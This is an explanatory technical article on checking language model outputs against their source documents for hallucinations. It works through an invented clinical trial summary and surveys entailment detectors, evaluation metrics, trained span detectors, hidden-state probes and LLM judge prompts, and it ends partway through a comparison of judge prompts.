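# Detecting hallucinations by checking language model outputs against their source documents: evaluator models, explanations and graphs

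## What it means to check an output against its source

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People use such models to summarise documents and to answer questions from them, often after a search step has fetched the documents (called retrieval-augmented generation). Even when given these documents, the model sometimes writes things that they do not support, which researchers call hallucinations.

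Checking an output against its source means judging, after the output is written, whether it is supported by the source document it should be based on. The verdict is "faithful" if the source supports all of the output, and "hallucinated" if the source contradicts or doesn't support some part of it. Some checkers also return an explanation, which is a stated reason for the verdict that a person can check, or mark a span, which is the exact stretch of words at fault. *GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) calls this the closed-domain problem, because only the source document counts as evidence. The open-domain problem would mean checking the output against everything known about the world.

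The checker is usually a language model too, either a trained detector or a judge. A trained detector is a model, most often a small one, trained specifically to decide whether a source supports a text. A judge is a general language model that is given both texts and instructed to decide the same thing. The term "evaluator model" covers both.

The check does not use the model that wrote the output. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how tests of hallucination detectors differ, uses the term "black-box" for detectors that work from text alone. These can check the output of a closed commercial service or a text whose author is unknown. White-box detectors use the generating model's word probabilities or internal activations, so they need an open model and often work with only one version of it. Some black-box methods also work without a source by comparing repeated answers with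 each other, but agreement among answers is only indirect evidence that a source supports them.

### The Harlow example

Take an invented source document:

> The Harlow clinic gave drug A to 60 patients and a placebo to 60 others. After twelve weeks, pain scores had fallen by 18% with the drug and by 15% with the placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dr Mensah, who led the trial until June, said a larger study was planned.

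And a summary of it:

> The Harlow clinic tested drug A in a trial with 120 patients. Pain fell by 18% in treated patients because of the drug. Dr Mensah, who leads the trial, said the health ministry will fund a larger study.

The summary reads well and stays on topic. It makes six claims, a claim being one statement that a reader can check by itself.

| Claim in the summary | What the source contains | Result |
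|---|---|---|
| 1. The clinic tested drug A | Drug A for 60 patients, a placebo for 60 | Supported |
| 2. The trial had 120 patients | Two groups of 60, no total | Supported, but only by addition |
| 3. Pain fell by 18% in treated patients | The same figure | Supported |
| 4. The drug caused the fall | A 15% fall with the placebo and no significant difference | Unsupported cause |
| 5. Dr Mensah leads the trial | Dr Mensah led it until June | Contradicted |
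| 6. The health ministry will fund a larger study | A planned study, with no mention of a ministry or of money | Unsupported addition |

Claim 4 is a hallucination because the source gives no grounds for crediting the drug with the fall, even though it does not contradict the claim. A difference that is not statistically significant is compatible with a small real effect, so the source does not show that the drug is useless.

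The summary also leaves out the placebo result, which a doctor would probably want to know first. This omission is a serious fault, but it is not a hallucination. The check tests whether the source supports what the output says. It does not test for omissions, so a summary that only copied the source's first sentence would pass, even if it was useless.

### Faithful and factual

A claim is faithful if the source document fully supports it, and factual if it is true in the world. If the health ministry really did promise money for the larger study, claim 6 is factual, but it is still a hallucination because nothing in the source supports it.

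An output can be faithful to its source without being true, or the reverse. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news item that misstates the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as *1988*. A summary that repeats the mistake is faithful but false, while one that corrects it without comment is true but unfaithful.

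A summary that silently corrects a mistake in its source counts as an error, even though the correction is true, because someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the document contains, and the correction conceals that. Checking against the source is also more practical, because one document is a limited body of evidence, whereas general knowledge, as Qi and colleagues observe, is hard to collect and encode.

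The rule applies to text written by people as well as by machines. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues asked trained annotators to mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Between 73% and 79% of the summaries from four summarisation systems contained at least one word that all three annotators marked, as did 77% of the sentences written by the BBC's own journalists. The journalists had added things they knew that the article did not mention. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions if they were true, though what should count as an error remains in dispute. Accepting true additions made little difference for the 2020 systems, because more than 90% of the information they added was wrong. Those systems are long out of date, so that proportion is no guide to current models.

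The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopts the distinction above, but notes that other researchers measure "factuality" against the source, which makes it the same as faithfulness. Sansford and colleagues use "factual" and "faithful" interchangeably.

### Entailment, contradiction and neither

Deciding whether one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis, is an old problem in computational linguistics called textual entailment or natural language inference. In hallucination detection, the source document is the premise and the model's output is the hypothesis. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) describes one family of lightweight detectors that works this way.

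*Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) defines the three possible answers by what must hold if the premise is true: the hypothesis must also be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction), or could be either (neutral). Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, gives an example from a widely used data set, whose premise is that a woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog. This premise entails that she is on the phone, contradicts the hypothesis that she is asleep, and is neutral on whether she is walking her dog.

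In practice, annotators apply a looser standard than "must be true". Poliak reprints the guidelines from an early series of entailment competitions, under which a premise entails a hypothesis if a person reading the premise would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The reader may draw on common background knowledge, such as the fact that a company has a chief executive, but the whole hypothesis has to follow. Background knowledge can help the reader interpret the premise but cannot supply a missing fact. For example, the premise that Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player does not entail that he is a Wimbledon champion, although he is. Reasonable annotators will sometimes disagree about whether background knowledge is helping to interpret the premise or supplying a missing fact.

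An output may also draw simple inferences from its source. In one of Poliak's examples, a company sold 3,000 more computers than a rival that sold exactly 2,500, so the hypothesis that the company sold 5,500 counts as entailed. The figure of 120 patients in the Harlow summary follows from the source in the same way. A checker that searches the source for the number 120 will not find it and may wrongly flag the figure as a hallucination.

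*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a trained detector that also writes explanations, turns the idea into a test sentence. A claim *c* passes if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to the given doc, *c* is true". Maynez and colleagues found early evidence that entailment was the right tool when they compared automatic scores with their annotators' judgments of faithfulness. An entailment model reached a rank correlation of 0.43, while ROUGE and BERTScore, which measure how closely a summary resembles a human-written one, stayed below 0.20. The entailment model's correlation was only moderate, but the model had learned from pairs of single sentences, not whole articles.

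Most detectors reduce the three answers to two. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents a family of small trained detectors that take a document *D* and a claim *c* and return *M*(*D*, *c*) = 1 for supported or 0 for unsupported, with contradiction and neutral both under 0. The stated reason is that contradictions were rare in the test data. *REFCHECKER* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) keeps all three labels. Two labels are enough if the only question is whether to trust the text. An editor repairing the text would find the distinction between contradiction and neutral useful, because they can correct claim 5 from the source but can only delete claim 6 or look for evidence elsewhere.

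Many papers use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination but define them differently. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the source and extrinsic if it adds material from outside the source. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) calls a statement intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the source and extrinsic if the source cannot verify it. Claim 4, which infers an unsupported cause from the source's own figures, is intrinsic by the first definition and extrinsic by the second. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses "extrinsic" for information that has no basis in the model's training data. The terms "contradicted" and "unsupported" avoid this ambiguity.

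### The unit of checking

The Harlow summary can go to an evaluator model whole or in pieces.

A check of the whole output gives one verdict, "hallucinated". That verdict is correct, but it doesn't show that the output contains three errors or where they are. For longer texts, the verdict may also be wrong. Hu and colleagues warn that checking a whole response can miss a local error, and the responses they collected from the model Llama 2 averaged 150 tokens (words or parts of words).

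When the summary is checked sentence by sentence, the first sentence passes and the other two fail. The second fails even though its 18% figure is correct, and the third gets only one verdict even though it contains two separate errors. A sentence may also depend on an earlier one for its meaning. "Treated patients" in the second sentence, for example, makes sense only to someone who has read the first. Some systems therefore add a step called decontextualisation, which rewrites each sentence to stand alone.

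Checking the summary claim by claim gives three supported claims and three hallucinated ones. This is the most informative result so far, but it depends on how the text is split into claims. If the splitter also listed "there was a trial", four of the seven claims would be supported, and the share of supported content would rise from 50% to 57% with no change in the summary. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat splitting as part of the detector, since errors in splitting affect the final score, as do errors in the verdicts.

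A triplet states a claim as a first entity, a relation and a second entity. Claim 5 becomes (Dr Mensah, leads, trial) and claim 6 becomes (health ministry, will fund, larger study). Triplets join where they share an entity. For example, (Harlow clinic, tested, drug A) and (drug A, caused, fall in pain) join at "drug A". A set of triplets joined in this way is a knowledge graph.

Finally, spans are pieces of the output's exact wording. In the Harlow summary, the natural spans are "because of the drug", "leads" and "the health ministry will fund".

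Verdicts on individual claims or words can be combined into a verdict on the whole response, but as Belikova and Rykov point out, a verdict on the whole response cannot show which claims or words were at fault. The usual rule for combining verdicts is strict. Sansford and colleagues, for example, declare an output inconsistent if a single triplet fails. This rule follows from the definition of faithful, but it makes a checker more likely to reject long outputs by mistake. Biographies of 110 to 150 words in one data set contain 26 to 41 separate facts, according to *MiniCheck*. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, an entirely faithful text with 30 claims has a 45% chance of failing.

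### Measuring a detector

Researchers test a detector by running it on outputs that people have already labelled and counting how often it agrees with the labels. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries are hallucinated, and a detector flags 25 summaries, 15 of them correctly.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Faithful | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

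Suppose an evaluator model checks 100 summaries, 20 of which contain hallucinations, and flags 25, 15 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flags that are correct (15 of 25, or 60%). Recall is the share of hallucinated summaries that are flagged (15 of 20, or 75%). Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct (85 of 100, or 85%).

That last figure makes the detector look better than it is, because a detector that never flagged anything would still score 80% by being right about the 80 faithful summaries. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the share of hallucinated outputs caught and the share of faithful outputs passed. Here that gives (75% + 87.5%) / 2 = 81.25%. The detector that never flags anything gets (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the same as random guessing.

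Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that balanced accuracy, which he calls macro recall, does not change when one class becomes more common, as long as the detector's success rate within each class stays the same. This matters because the share of hallucinated outputs varies between test sets, ranging from 29% to 50% in four that Chen and colleagues list.

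The same stability can mislead a user. Suppose the detector above checks 1,000 summaries, of which 20 are hallucinated. It still catches 15 of them, and its balanced accuracy is still 81.25%. But it also wrongly flags one in eight of the 980 faithful summaries, or about 122, so its precision drops to 11%. Most statements that models generate are correct, as *MiniCheck* notes, so the false alarm rate often determines whether a detector is usable.

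This does affect macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for the hallucinated class and the F1 for the faithful class. For the 100 summaries, these are 66.7% and 90.3%, so macro-F1 is 78.5%; for the 1,000 summaries, it falls to about 56%. A macro-F1 and a balanced accuracy are therefore not comparable, even for the same detector on the same data. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found a second formula in use under the same name, which averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them. It gives 78.9% on the 100 summaries, but the two formulas can differ by as much as 50 percentage points.

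All of these measures need a yes-or-no verdict, but most trained detectors produce a score, which a threshold converts into a verdict. A threshold that flags more outputs catches more hallucinations but also raises more false alarms. *MiniCheck* fixes the threshold at the midpoint of the scale, normally 0.5, rather than tuning it for each data set, so that the results resemble what a user would get on new material.

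AUROC, which does not require choosing a threshold, is the chance that a detector scores a random hallucinated output as more suspect than a random faithful one. The 20 hallucinated and 80 faithful summaries form 1,600 such pairs, and a detector that orders 1,440 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of consistency measures, recommends AUROC over correlations because it is easier to interpret, and *WeCheck* (2022) uses it because it requires no threshold. A good AUROC means that a workable threshold may exist but does not identify it, and a detector that ranks outputs well can still classify them poorly at a threshold of 0.5.

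Spans need their own measures because two people can mark the same error differently. If an annotator marks "the health ministry will fund a larger study" and the detector marks "the health ministry will fund", exact match, which requires identical boundaries, gives 0, and character F1, which counts shared characters, gives 0.79. Belikova and Rykov propose a third measure that counts any prediction inside the annotated span as correct. It gives 1 here, but it would also give 1 if the detector marked only a single letter of the span. Belikova and Rykov also scored human annotators against the majority of their fellow annotators on 154 English outputs. The average was 0.65 by character F1 and 0.29 by exact match, so a detector with a low exact-match score may do no worse than a person.

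## Small models trained to detect unsupported text

A trained detector receives a passage from the source document and a sentence or claim from the output. It returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the passage supports the claim. Most of these detectors have between 100 million and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so they can run on a single graphics processor. They learn from thousands or millions of pairs of texts labeled with the right answer, and much of what they can do depends on those pairs.

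### From a long source to one verdict

Many detectors accept only a few hundred tokens at a time, and source documents are often longer. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the source document into chunks, normally at the ends of sentences.
2. Split the output into sentences or claims.
3. Give the model every pair of one chunk and one claim, and read off the probability of support.
4. For each claim, keep the highest probability over all the chunks.
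5. Pass the claim if that probability reaches a threshold *t*, and flag it otherwise.

If the chunks are *D*₁ to *Dₙ* and *M* is the model, the score of a claim *c* is

*score*(*c*) = max { *M*(*D*₁, *c*), *M*(*D*₂, *c*), …, *M*(*Dₙ*, *c*) }

and the claim passes if *score*(*c*) ≥ *t*. The maximum makes sense because a source has to support a claim only once. Most chunks deal with other subjects, and their low scores should not count against the claim.

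Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, showed why splitting texts into sentences helps. Their example pairs a four-sentence document with a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the document. An entailment model given both texts whole put the probability of entailment at 0.91. When the same model scored each summary sentence against each document sentence, the highest scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the unsupported sentence was easy to identify.

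Laban and colleagues then averaged the three scores to get 0.67 for the whole summary. Averaging is risky because this summary would pass at a threshold of 0.5, and one bad sentence lowers the average less in a longer summary. The lowest sentence score is a better check for someone who wants to catch every hallucination.

Taking the maximum can also fail, because it uses only the score of the best single chunk and can't combine evidence from two. The Harlow source fits in one chunk, but suppose it were part of a long report and a chunk ended after its first sentence. The source supports the claim "The 60 patients who took drug A had an 18% fall in pain", but the first chunk gives the number of patients without the pain scores, and the second gives the 18% without the number of patients. If the model returns 0.2 for the first chunk and 0.4 for the second, the maximum is 0.4 and the detector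 wrongly flags the claim.

Scoring a claim against each part of a document separately, and accepting it if any part supports it, can hide a contradiction. Suppose page one of a long report names Dr Mensah as the trial's leader, and page ten says that Dr Mensah left in June. Page one supports the claim that Dr Mensah leads the trial, so the claim passes whatever score page ten receives.

Each extra chunk adds another chance of a mistake. If an irrelevant chunk has a 1% chance of a falsely high score, and the mistakes are independent, an unsupported claim has about a 40% chance of passing when checked against 50 such chunks. Laban and colleagues tried to reduce this risk with a second version of SummaC, which sorts all the scores for a summary sentence into 50 bins and applies learned weights to the counts, so that a single falsely high score matters less. Balanced accuracy on six sets of news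 summaries rose from 72.1% to 74.4%.

The best chunk size depends on the model's training data. With one entailment model, SummaC's simple version scored 71.2% on two-sentence chunks and 57.4% on whole documents. With a model trained on an additional data set, it scored slightly higher on whole documents (73.1%) than on two-sentence chunks (72.5%).

### Training data, from entailment pairs to synthetic documents

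SummaC changed only how existing entailment models were applied, whereas AlignScore (2023) changed the training. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes AlignScore as a RoBERTa model (a small language model that processes text but does not generate it) trained on data from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase and fact verification. Its training used 4.7 million examples. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each output sentence against the chunks, keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages the results.

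The software company Vectara released the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, or HHEM, in 2023. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that HHEM has been downloaded more than 3.5 million times and that Vectara uses it to rank over 130 language models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. The open version, HHEM-2.1, has only 110 million parameters. Vectara keeps most details of its training confidential.

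*MiniCheck* argued that earlier detectors had learned from unsuitable data. A sentence from a language model often contains several facts, and the evidence for one fact may be spread across several sentences of the source. Ordinary entailment data contain few such cases, and paying people to label real errors is expensive. *MiniCheck* therefore used GPT-4 to write synthetic training examples by two methods.

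The first method starts with a human-written claim and generates documents to go with it. A language model splits the claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together. For the fact that Dr Mensah led the trial until June, the pair might be "Dr Mensah took charge of the trial in January" and "Dr Mensah handed it over five months later". GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all the sentences, which gives a supported example. To make an unsupported example, GPT-4 writes the document again without one sentence of a pair, after confirming that the remaining material does not imply the fact. Because the same claim appears with both supporting documents and very similar ones that do not support it, a model cannot learn the answer from the claim alone.

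The second method starts from real documents, because invented ones differ from those a detector has to check in use. GPT-4 summarises each third of a document in one sentence. The developers delete the sentences of that third one at a time, and GPT-4 labels which facts in the summary sentence are still supported. They also test each summary sentence against the other two thirds, where any support is likely to be indirect.

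The two recipes produced only 14,000 training examples. The largest of the original MiniCheck models, with 770 million parameters, was trained on these and 21,000 older entailment examples. It averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that MiniCheck's developers assembled from ten sets of human-labelled claims. AlignScore averaged 70.4%, and GPT-4, then among the strongest general models, averaged 75.3%.

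MiniCheck's labels still depend on GPT-4's judgment, so GPT-4's mistakes enter the training data. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) also found the examples too easy. They counted how many linked relations a reader must follow to verify a supported claim. In MiniCheck's document-based examples, 29% of these claims needed two or more relations. The share was 49% to 57%, depending on the task, in RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 outputs from six 2023 language models in which people marked the unsupported spans.

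FactCG's recipe controls how many relations a claim combines. GPT-4o extracts triplets from a document, and these form a graph. A program picks a chain of three or four linked relations from the graph. To make a supported example, GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the whole chain. To make an unsupported one, it then removes one of those relations from the document. The labels follow from this construction, so no model has to judge whether the document supports the claim, but the unsupported label is correct only if GPT-4o removes the relation completely. Lei and colleagues made further examples from question-answering data sets whose questions require several facts.

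The best FactCG model averaged 77.2% on a version of LLM-AggreFact with eleven data sets, compared with 75.5% for the best MiniCheck model under the same conditions. Lei and colleagues ran each experiment once, so chance may account for part of that gap. More convincingly, removing the new data lowered the average for all three base models they tried, by 1.3 to 3.1 points.

### Marking the unsupported words

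A detector of this kind flags a claim as unsupported but doesn't identify which words are wrong. Splitting the output into smaller claims narrows down where the error is. Another approach is to label the output token by token.

Kovács and Recski (2025) built *LettuceDetect* on ModernBERT, a small model that reads long inputs but doesn't generate text. The detector takes the source, question and answer together, up to 4,096 tokens. The longest RAGTruth example has 2,632 tokens, so it needs neither chunks nor the maximum rule. The model returns a probability that each answer token is unsupported, and a program joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into spans. In the Harlow summary, high scores for "because", "of", "the" and "drug" would give one span, while a score of 0.4 for "the" would split it into two.

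Kovács and Recski trained the detector on RAGTruth's human annotations. On RAGTruth's test set, the larger version (396 million parameters) reached an F1 of 79.2% for deciding whether an answer contained a hallucination, but a span-F1 (another name for character F1) of only 58.9% for locating the unsupported text. It did worst on summaries, where it found only 35% of the unsupported characters.

LettuceDetect works on prose, but language models now also write code, where one wrong name can break a program, and report the results of commands. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a span benchmark for this material, with 74,285 new examples. Each example starts from a correct answer, which for code is the actual repair that programmers made to a public project. A language model proposes replacing a short piece of the answer with something plausible but wrong,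 and a program makes the replacement, so the exact position of the error is known. If the edit invents a function name, the label covers only that name. Automatic checks rejected about half of the attempted edits to code.

Kovács and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on these data, RAGTruth and PsiloQA, a set of questions and answers in 14 languages. The model accepts up to 32,768 tokens and writes out the unsupported spans as text. Its span-F1 was 0.689 over the whole test set, but scores varied widely between data sources. The judge in the comparison is gpt-oss-120b, an open general-purpose model given a general instruction.

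| Source of the test examples | Trained 2B detector, span-F1 | gpt-oss-120b as judge, span-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Software project descriptions | 0.866 | 0.666 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.817 | 0.658 |
| Research papers | 0.749 | 0.602 |
| Output of developer tools | 0.719 | 0.331 |
| Code | 0.602 | 0.177 |
| RAGTruth | 0.574 | not tested |

On code, LettuceDetect's larger version scored 0.17, and the best judge reached 0.22 even with an instruction written for the task. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, which gives one verdict per answer, caught every hallucinated answer, but only half of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. Since half of the test answers contained an error, it must have flagged nearly all of them. These methods probably did poorly because a repair consists of new code, which is not in the existing files. The programmer's request justifies the new code, and training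 on summaries does not teach a detector to take requests into account.

The benchmark favours the 2B model because it was trained on errors made in the same way as those in the test. The model's lowest score is on RAGTruth, which contains real errors marked by people, and it did no better there than the much smaller LettuceDetect. Artificial errors may be easier to locate, since each is a short, clean replacement. The authors reviewed all the code test examples with a model's help, but most of the other new labels had only automatic checks.

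*SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning and then lists the unsupported spans. In this kind of training, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. The reward for an attempt is its span-F1, or 1 if the model correctly lists nothing.

This reward alone is not enough to train the model well. In the Harlow summary, the wrong word, "leads", has only five characters, so an attempt that marks "who leads the trial" finds the error but scores only 0.42. Hard examples pose a second problem. Training weights each attempt by how far its reward is above or below its group's average, so the model learns nothing from an example if every attempt at it earns zero.

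Dong and colleagues added a teacher, a larger language model that comments on the detector's failed attempt and asks a guiding question without giving away the answer. The detector then tries again, and its reward shrinks with each extra round so that it doesn't learn to depend on hints. After training, the detector works without the teacher. It reached a span-F1 of 63.3% on RAGTruth, compared with 60.2% for reinforcement learning without a teacher and 58.7% for the same base model trained only on worked examples. When the teacher was allowed to reveal the answer, the score fell to 61.7%.

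SOPO's lead over LettuceDetect, which scored 58.9% overall, was widest on summaries (55.7% against 44.6%) and smaller on texts written from structured data (66.0% against 60.0%). LettuceDetect was slightly better on question answering. SOPO is also slower than a model that labels all the tokens in one pass, because it writes a chain of reasoning for each check. Dong and colleagues repeated the test runs ten times but did not repeat the training, so it is uncertain how much the result would vary between training runs.

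### Grounding probes

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, give a general language model the source, the question and the finished answer. They then use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer, rather than a generated response. This model, the observer, need not be the one that wrote the answer, so the method also works on the output of closed services.

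The calculation is short. The observer reads the text once. The method takes the hidden states at a layer near the middle, averages them over the tokens of the answer and compresses the result to 512 numbers, *x*. A simple classifier, the probe, then computes

*P*(hallucinated) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

where *w* is a list of 512 learned weights, *b* is a learned constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Training sets only the probe and leaves the observer as it was. Reading the last layer instead of a middle one lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08.

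When trained on 15,090 RAGTruth answers, probes on four observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth's test set. MiniCheck's 770-million-parameter model scored 0.663. Directly asking the same four observer models whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728.

These comparisons make the probe look better than it is. The probe was trained on RAGTruth, unlike MiniCheck. LettuceDetect was also trained on it, and its larger version reached 0.864, only 0.03 below the best probe. The direct question used the same untested wording for all four observers. A score of 0.418 is worse than guessing, which suggests a poorly suited prompt more than an incapable model, so Rathmayr and colleagues treat the direct-question scores as lower bounds. The mixture of tasks in the test set also raises the probe's score, because some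 tasks produce far more hallucinations than others and a detector can score higher by telling the tasks apart. Averaged over the separate tasks, the best probe's AUROC falls to 0.859.

The probe and LettuceDetect seem to detect different errors. Averaging their scores raised AUROC to 0.924. The probe contributed most on summaries, where LettuceDetect is weakest.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) gave reason to doubt that any such probe would work on new data. It tested detectors that use a model's internal states and found them no better than random outside the data they had learned from. Grounding probes did better, but unevenly. On HaluEval, which was not used to train them, they scored 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain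 the lower dialogue scores. It does contain summaries, so training on one type of task evidently doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on new data of the same type.

### Thresholds, new material and surface cues

The accuracy of some detectors depends heavily on the threshold. On FactCheck-GPT, one of the data sets in LLM-AggreFact, the trained version of SummaC had a balanced accuracy of 53.4% at the fixed threshold in *MiniCheck*, but 74.2% when Lei and colleagues chose the best threshold for that data set. MiniCheck's 770-million-parameter model rose only from 74.7% to 76.8%, because its scores mostly lie near 0 or 1. Choosing a threshold this way requires labelled examples from the material to be checked, which a new user may not have.

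A detector's F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are. At a threshold of 0.5, the best grounding probe had an F1 of 0.763 on the whole RAGTruth test set but only about 0.40 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, of which roughly 10% contained hallucinations. Part of that drop occurs because F1 falls as hallucinations become rarer, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. The drop still affects users, and Rathmayr and colleagues advise setting a new threshold wherever the hallucination rate differs from RAGTruth's.

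New material is a harder problem because a better threshold cannot fix a poor ranking. Tamber and colleagues tested several detectors on four sets of summaries, giving each detector the whole summary at once. The figures are balanced accuracies in per cent.

| Detector | AggreFact (older summarisers) | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench (newer language models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
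| HHEM-2.1, 110 million parameters | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| AlignScore, 355 million | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| MiniCheck, 355 million | 74.2 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |

All four models did reasonably well on summaries from older systems, which resemble the data this research was first developed on. Only the largest kept its accuracy on the next two sets. FaithBench uses articles on which detectors, including HHEM, had disagreed, so its results understate how well the models would do in ordinary use. But they also show that the models help little with cases that are hard to judge.

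Detectors have been tested less on long sources. None of MiniCheck's test sets requires a detector to combine widely separated evidence, as its developers acknowledge. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, examined six automatic measures, including SummaC, AlignScore and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, on science fiction stories, human rights judgments and sets of computer science papers. For each summary sentence, they retrieved the most similar source sentences with some surrounding text, scored the summary sentence against each snippet and kept the highest score. They then had GPT-4o reword the summaries without changing the meaning, so a sound detector's scores should not have changed.

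None of the six was stable throughout. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply for reworded summaries of court judgments. MiniCheck's scores changed least, but it had trouble with negations, as when a rewrite turns "failed" into "did not succeed". All six became less reliable for claims that resemble many parts of the source, such as a sentence that sums up a whole story. Including more context around each snippet helped in some domains. Nobody labelled the summaries, so the experiment measures consistency rather than accuracy, but a score that changes when only the wording changes at least partly reflects something other than whether the source supports the summary.

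Small models trained to detect unsupported text may rely partly on surface resemblance between the source and the summary. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) trained a classifier on only superficial features, such as how many words the source and summary share. They called a summary easy if this classifier was confidently right about it and hard if it was confidently wrong. SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck all did worse on the hard summaries. Some drop was to be expected, because the hard summaries were selected as cases where surface features mislead, and word overlap is usually a legitimate clue.

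Their other experiments found more serious problems. Adding a sentence copied from the source to a flawed summary often raised its score as much as correcting the flaw did. Appending phrases with no factual content also raised the scores of several detectors, sometimes by more than the difference in scores between a less faithful summariser and a more faithful one. Anyone who uses such a score to rank or train language models should expect padding to increase it.

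Lei and colleagues tested directly whether detectors use the evidence. They took claims that need at least two source sentences to support them, deleted one of the necessary sentences and ran the detector again. A detector that had passed a claim should now reject it. AlignScore rejected only 18% of the claims it had correctly passed before. The MiniCheck models rejected 34% to 38%, and FactCG, which was trained on documents with missing links, rejected 45% to 54%.

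## General language models as judges

A judge works from written instructions, so it needs no training pairs. It can usually read the whole source at once and combine evidence that a detector working in chunks would separate. But its verdicts depend heavily on the wording of the instructions and the choice of model.

Most published judge scores are for models from 2024 and 2025, which companies have since replaced with stronger ones. The scores are therefore better evidence of which design choices matter than of how accurate a judge would be today.

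### A prompt for the Harlow summary

A judge's prompt normally contains the source, the output, a definition of what counts as unsupported and a format for the answer. A short prompt for the Harlow summary could read:

> Below are a source document and a summary of it. Check the summary against the source and nothing else. A statement is supported if it follows from the source, including by paraphrase or simple arithmetic. It is unsupported if the source contradicts it or gives no grounds for it, even if it is true.
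>
> For each sentence of the summary, quote the source passage that bears on it, explain whether the passage supports the whole sentence, and answer "supported", "contradicted" or "not in the source". Then give one verdict on the whole summary: "faithful" if every sentence is supported, "hallucinated" if not.
>
> Source document: (the Harlow report)
>
> Summary: (the Harlow summary)

A judge is most likely to miss the error "because of the drug". The 18% in the same sentence matches the source, and drugs often reduce pain, so the judge has to connect the sentence with the placebo result to see the problem. A judge that accepts loose paraphrase might also pass "leads" for "led until June". The ministry's funding should be the easiest error to catch, since the source never mentions a ministry. But if a real ministry had announced such funding, the judge might pass the claim because it learned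 about the funding in training.

A judge that requires a direct quotation may wrongly flag the figure of 120 patients. Its verdict on the summary, "hallucinated", would then be correct but for the wrong reason.

### The wording acts as a threshold

Users can adjust a trained detector's threshold, but most judges return only a verdict, so the wording of the prompt determines how readily they flag an output.

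Some of the clearest measurements come from FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark that ranks language models by how well their answers keep to a supplied document. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven prompts with three judges on about 400 human-labelled answers, about 60 of which contained hallucinations. The table shows the January 2025 results for four of the prompts. Each cell gives the share of hallucinated answers that the judge caught, then the share of faithful answers that it wrongly flagged.

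| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole answer | 27% / 7% | 5% / 4% | 6% / 1% |
| A label and a source excerpt for each sentence | 53% / 31% | 31% / 4% | 47% / 12% |
| The same, with stricter rules for support | 66% / 35% | 44% / 5% | 68% / 17% |
| Sentence labels with a double-check | 74% / 49% | 63% / 21% | 82% / 39% |

With the first prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini passed nearly everything. The third prompt tells the judge to label a sentence "unsupported" unless it can find indisputable evidence, and to use world knowledge only if it is "truly trivial". With each step down the table, the judges caught more hallucinations but usually raised more false alarms, as happens when someone moves a detector's threshold. The double-check made GPT-4o too strict, and its balanced accuracy fell from 75% to 72%.

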